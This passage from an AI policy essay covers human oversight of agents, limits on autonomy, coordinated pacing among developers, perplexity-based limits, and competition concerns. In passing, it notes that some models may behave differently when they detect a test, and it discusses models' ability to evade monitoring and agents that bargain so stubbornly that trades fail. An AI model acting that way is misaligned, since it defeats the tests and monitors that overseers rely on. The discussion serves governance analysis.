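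An inspector can confirm that a firm employs a reviewer much more easily than whether that reviewer would catch a serious error, so a firm competing on cost has reason to provide the cheapest oversight that passes inspection. A reviewer who handles 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds for each, which may formally satisfy the rule. Regulators could require firms to plant known errors and report how many their reviewers catch. Even then, Article 14 would not cover most agents that write code or handle office work, or the agents that developers use for their own AI research.

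### Limiting autonomy itself

A ban on some kinds of autonomy would remove a choice that competition might otherwise reward. Mitchell and her co-authors propose that nobody develop fully autonomous agents. Other researchers would keep AI as an adviser, at least for important decisions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probabilities of different answers to a question. The system would have no goals of its own. It could help human scientists, and it could act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. For example, if the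 limit were 0.01%, it would block a command with an estimated 2% chance of destroying customer records.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would make checking easier instead of prohibiting autonomy, so it would fit the deployer's incentives. But its estimates would have to be reliable for rare and unfamiliar harms, and nobody has yet shown such reliability at the scale of today's leading models.

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in Gulf Times for AI that advises people. He thinks people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and that an industry focused on autonomous agents will automate more jobs and spread prosperity less widely. His most unusual argument is that agents could bargain so stubbornly that worthwhile trades fail. Suppose a part costs a supplier $60 to make and is worth $100 to a manufacturer. A sale at any price in between benefits both and creates $40 of value. Few human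 buyers would hold firm at a maximum of $65, because most people lack the nerve and care about their reputation. But the manufacturer could train an agent never to pay more than $65, and a supplier with no other customers would have to accept. If the supplier then gets an agent that never takes less than $95, there is no deal and the $40 is lost.

Competition can also reward harmful autonomy in this way, since each company gains from a stubborn agent as long as the other side doesn't have one, but everyone is worse off when both do. An AI adviser might recommend the same tactic, but a person would decide whether to follow it. Companies can also make people stubborn, though, for example by forbidding their buyers to go above a fixed price, which weakens the argument for advisers. And using AI only as an adviser would lose the extra output that autonomous systems produce, even in routine work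 where they do little harm.

Limits of this kind are also hard to define. A programmer can ask an advice-only model which command to run next, have a short script run it, and repeat. The model still only gives advice, but the whole system is an agent. A rule that a person must make the final decision has a similar gap, because a supplier who receives an offer can't tell whether a person thought about it or just clicked to approve it.

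Even a clear limit can fail if rivals don't accept it. Anthropic kept its restriction on autonomous weapons, and the Department of War turned to other suppliers. A limit is more likely to last if someone other than the deployer enforces it. A bank could refuse large payments unless a second person confirms them, and a booking system could reject changes that no customer should be able to make. These limits would apply to every agent that uses the service, and the bank or booking company can see each request without knowing how the agent works.

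### Slowing down together

Agreements among developers address a different problem. Each developer may be willing to slow down only if the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a supporting statement from OpenAI, which expects that AI may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The letter is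 meant to make a later agreement possible, since developers can't rely on a limit that nobody knows how to check. It doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

Another letter, posted on the New York State Assembly (2026) website in September, went further by calling on all leading developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for governments to act, and to let third parties verify it.

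Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to want an agreement between firms as well as more safety research. In a version of their model where danger rises steadily as the gap between capability and safety grows, two firms can get stuck in a race even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can. An agreement could change what each firm expects of the other, but only if each can see the other's internal models as well as its products.

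In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation that would make some of this visible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development generally. Embedded evaluators would have access much like an employee's, so they could see models and practices that the company has not made public. Anthropic has started working with some embedded evaluators. In June, Amodei had compared the testing he wanted with the technical tests that aircraft must pass. The comparison is imperfect because some recent AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, which aircraft do not do.

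The speed limit bears most directly on autonomy because it aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The legislation Amodei has in mind would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

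How much research a developer loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how often new models arrive and how much they speed up research. Suppose a developer trains one every 120 days, and each doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, 120 days with the new model produce as much as 240 days with the old one. If the developer keeps using the old model for the first 14 days, the total falls to 226, a loss of 6%. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the loss would be between 25% and 38%. The longer wait would give people much more time to study the new model, but a company that adopted it alone would fall behind quickly.

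Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, though for weeks rather than years.

Amodei also thinks that competition can reward safety. When one of Anthropic's practices persuades recruits to join, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence. It is plausible for practices that recruits can see, but safeguards they never hear about can't attract them. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence when it leads the field, and that leading speeds the field up.

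### What a shared limit could measure

Developers who agree to a limit need a way to tell when they have reached it. In November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep building smarter AI while preserving human control. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair if the companies can decide for themselves when their safeguards are adequate, but less fair if others have to agree.

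OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a measure called perplexity. It captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ log p(actual next token)

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at log-perplexity scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants developers to stop at common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can better understand and monitor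 AI behaviour. One possible milestone for this is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Such limits might not last long. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's scores on its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one, which is very little time to invent a better way of monitoring AI.

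The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log loss of 91. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they score 0.91 and 0.70 per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this if every company used the same text.

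Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own scores, but argues that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

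OpenAI's record suggests that this was not a rare exception. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have done little to slow the development of reasoning models during that time.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their scores look worse without making their models weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would do badly at predicting ordinary text that contains the letter. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other pacing proposals.

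Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to cause misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

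Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The speedup in research comes closest to measuring autonomy where it matters most for the race. A limit on capability alone would still allow a company to let its existing models do more without approval. It might even encourage this, since companies with equally capable models would have to compete in other ways.

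### Incumbents and foreign rivals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Other critics have warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies' profits.

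The objection that safety rules favor large developers is strongest against requirements with a high fixed cost. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.5% of it, while one with $100 million pays half. Exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier would remove most of this burden. A capability limit has nearly the opposite effect, because the leaders have to wait while others catch up. The objection is therefore a good reason to examine how each rule affects small developers, but a weak reason to reject every rule. A private agreement to slow down poses a greater risk to competition, because the rivals could also agree to keep prices high, and competition law may prohibit such an agreement.

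Foreign developers are a harder problem, because an American law would not bind them. If American companies were eight months ahead and slowed to half speed while their foreign rivals continued at full speed, the lead would disappear in 16 months. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would combine pacing at home with export controls and an agreement with China on safety, so that the lead offsets some of the delay.

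Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In that case, both could hold back without a common government if the danger is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. Some researchers have suggested enforcing an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, but this could itself start a conflict. Inspection would be safer but intrusive. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't tell from the building whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Each country would have to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable laboratories to check how capable a secret model is or how much research it does unsupervised.
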